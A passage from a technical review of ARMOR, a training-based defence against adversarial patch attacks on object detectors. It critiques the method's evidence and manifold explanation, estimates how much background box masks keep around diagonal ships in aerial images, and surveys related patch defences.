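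The printed patch on real cars was about as effective as the digital one. The clean scores listed for the printed patch exactly match those for the 63 digital test images, so its clean and patched scores probably come from different footage. The paper gives no result for a printed random sheet.

The toy cars, which had pull-back motors, stood in for fast traffic because driving real cars fast in a small area was unsafe. In this test, ARMOR was less accurate than the fine-tuned detector without any attack, scoring 0.65 against 0.95. Its developers suspect that a detector trained to rely on the car itself loses more accuracy when the car is blurred. If so, ships could pose the same problem when haze or low resolution blurs their outlines.

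### The manifold explanation

The stated rationale for ARMOR uses the idea of a data manifold. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and they are thought to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. A perturbation can push an image off this surface by exploiting irrelevant detail, such as background texture, or move it along the surface by changing features that matter. An earlier method projects images onto the surface with a generative model, then trains on attacks that stay on it. ARMOR blacks out backgrounds instead of projecting the images, and trains on random patches instead of these attacks.

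To test the explanation, the developers compared features from a late layer of ARMOR and of the original detector. ARMOR's features had a slightly lower estimated dimension (1.64 versus 1.74) and lay closer to a flat surface locally (error of 0.37 versus 0.41). The direction in which an attack moved the features also varied more from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.24 versus 0.04. The developers take this to mean that there is no one consistent direction for attacks on ARMOR to exploit.

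This is weak support. The difference in dimension is about a fifth of the standard deviation of either estimate. The original detector had also never been trained on images of the street, so ordinary fine-tuning could have caused all three differences. A comparison with the fine-tuned detector would have shown whether it did. The ablation supports the method's effectiveness more strongly than the manifold analysis supports the explanation for it.

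### What the mask keeps around a diagonal ship

No published ARMOR result covers ships, so the figures in this part are calculations from box geometry. Blacking out the background works only as well as the labelled box fits the object. For an object at an angle θ to the image's horizontal axis, between 0° and 90°, the upright box is larger than the object by a factor of

```
kept area / object area = 1 + ( (r² + 1) / 2r ) · sin 2θ
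```

For a ship with r = 5 at 45°, the factor is 3.6, so background would make up about 72% of the pixels the mask keeps. The share is 47% at only 10°, and it averages 62% of the kept area for ships spread evenly over all headings. For a car with r = 2.5 at 45°, the share would be 59%. ARMOR doesn't report results by heading, so it is unclear how much background its masks kept.

For a ship at sea, most of what remains would be water. For a ship moored in a row, it would include parts of neighbouring hulls, so the mask would do little to make the detector rely on the ship itself.

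Oriented labels, which datasets such as DOTA already have, would make the mask fit the ship. But the edge of the black area would then trace the ship's exact rectangle, and an oriented detector could learn θ from that edge instead of from the hull. ARMOR's detector made a similar mistake with upright boxes when it classified every unmasked region as a car. The mixed phase might correct this mistake too. A trainer could also rotate each mask by a few random degrees and widen it slightly so that its edge no longer showed the exact angle, but neither idea has been tested.

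Patch size needs the same care. Li and colleagues set the side of a training patch to about 28% of the upright box's diagonal. For the 100 × 20 pixel ship at 45°, the patch would be 34 pixels wide, while the hull is only 20. If the patch were centred on the ship and aligned with the image axes, it would cover 38% of the hull, and a third of the patch would fall on the water.

### Other patch training for aerial detectors

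*Robust object detection under adversarial patch attacks in vision* presents Ad_YOLO+, a version of YOLOv5x with an added layer that detects patches as well as the objects beneath them. It was trained on a mixture of COCO and VisDrone, a set of drone images, and is meant to handle patches that vary in scale, position and orientation, as they would when seen from a moving drone. The reported gains are on the adversarial dataset built for training, so they don't show how the detector copes with unfamiliar patches. The abstract mentions neither predicted angles nor angle error.

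Older defences for overhead images mostly clean up the image instead of hardening the detector. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* locates the patch and fills it in, but also strengthens the detector's features against patches. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) treats patches on objects in drone images as occlusions and removes them. Like ARMOR, it does not train on adversarial patches.

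*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that, in tests on general object detectors, training data with more varied patches improved the average precision of existing defences by 15.09%. It also reports that adaptive attacks could get past many existing defences. These findings suggest that a defence tuned to one kind of roof patch deserves little trust until it has been tested on others.

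Woo and Lee recommend adversarial training with patches placed on and around cars, but they do not test it. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 publications on patch-robust training that used an oriented object detector for aerial imagery or measured angle error.
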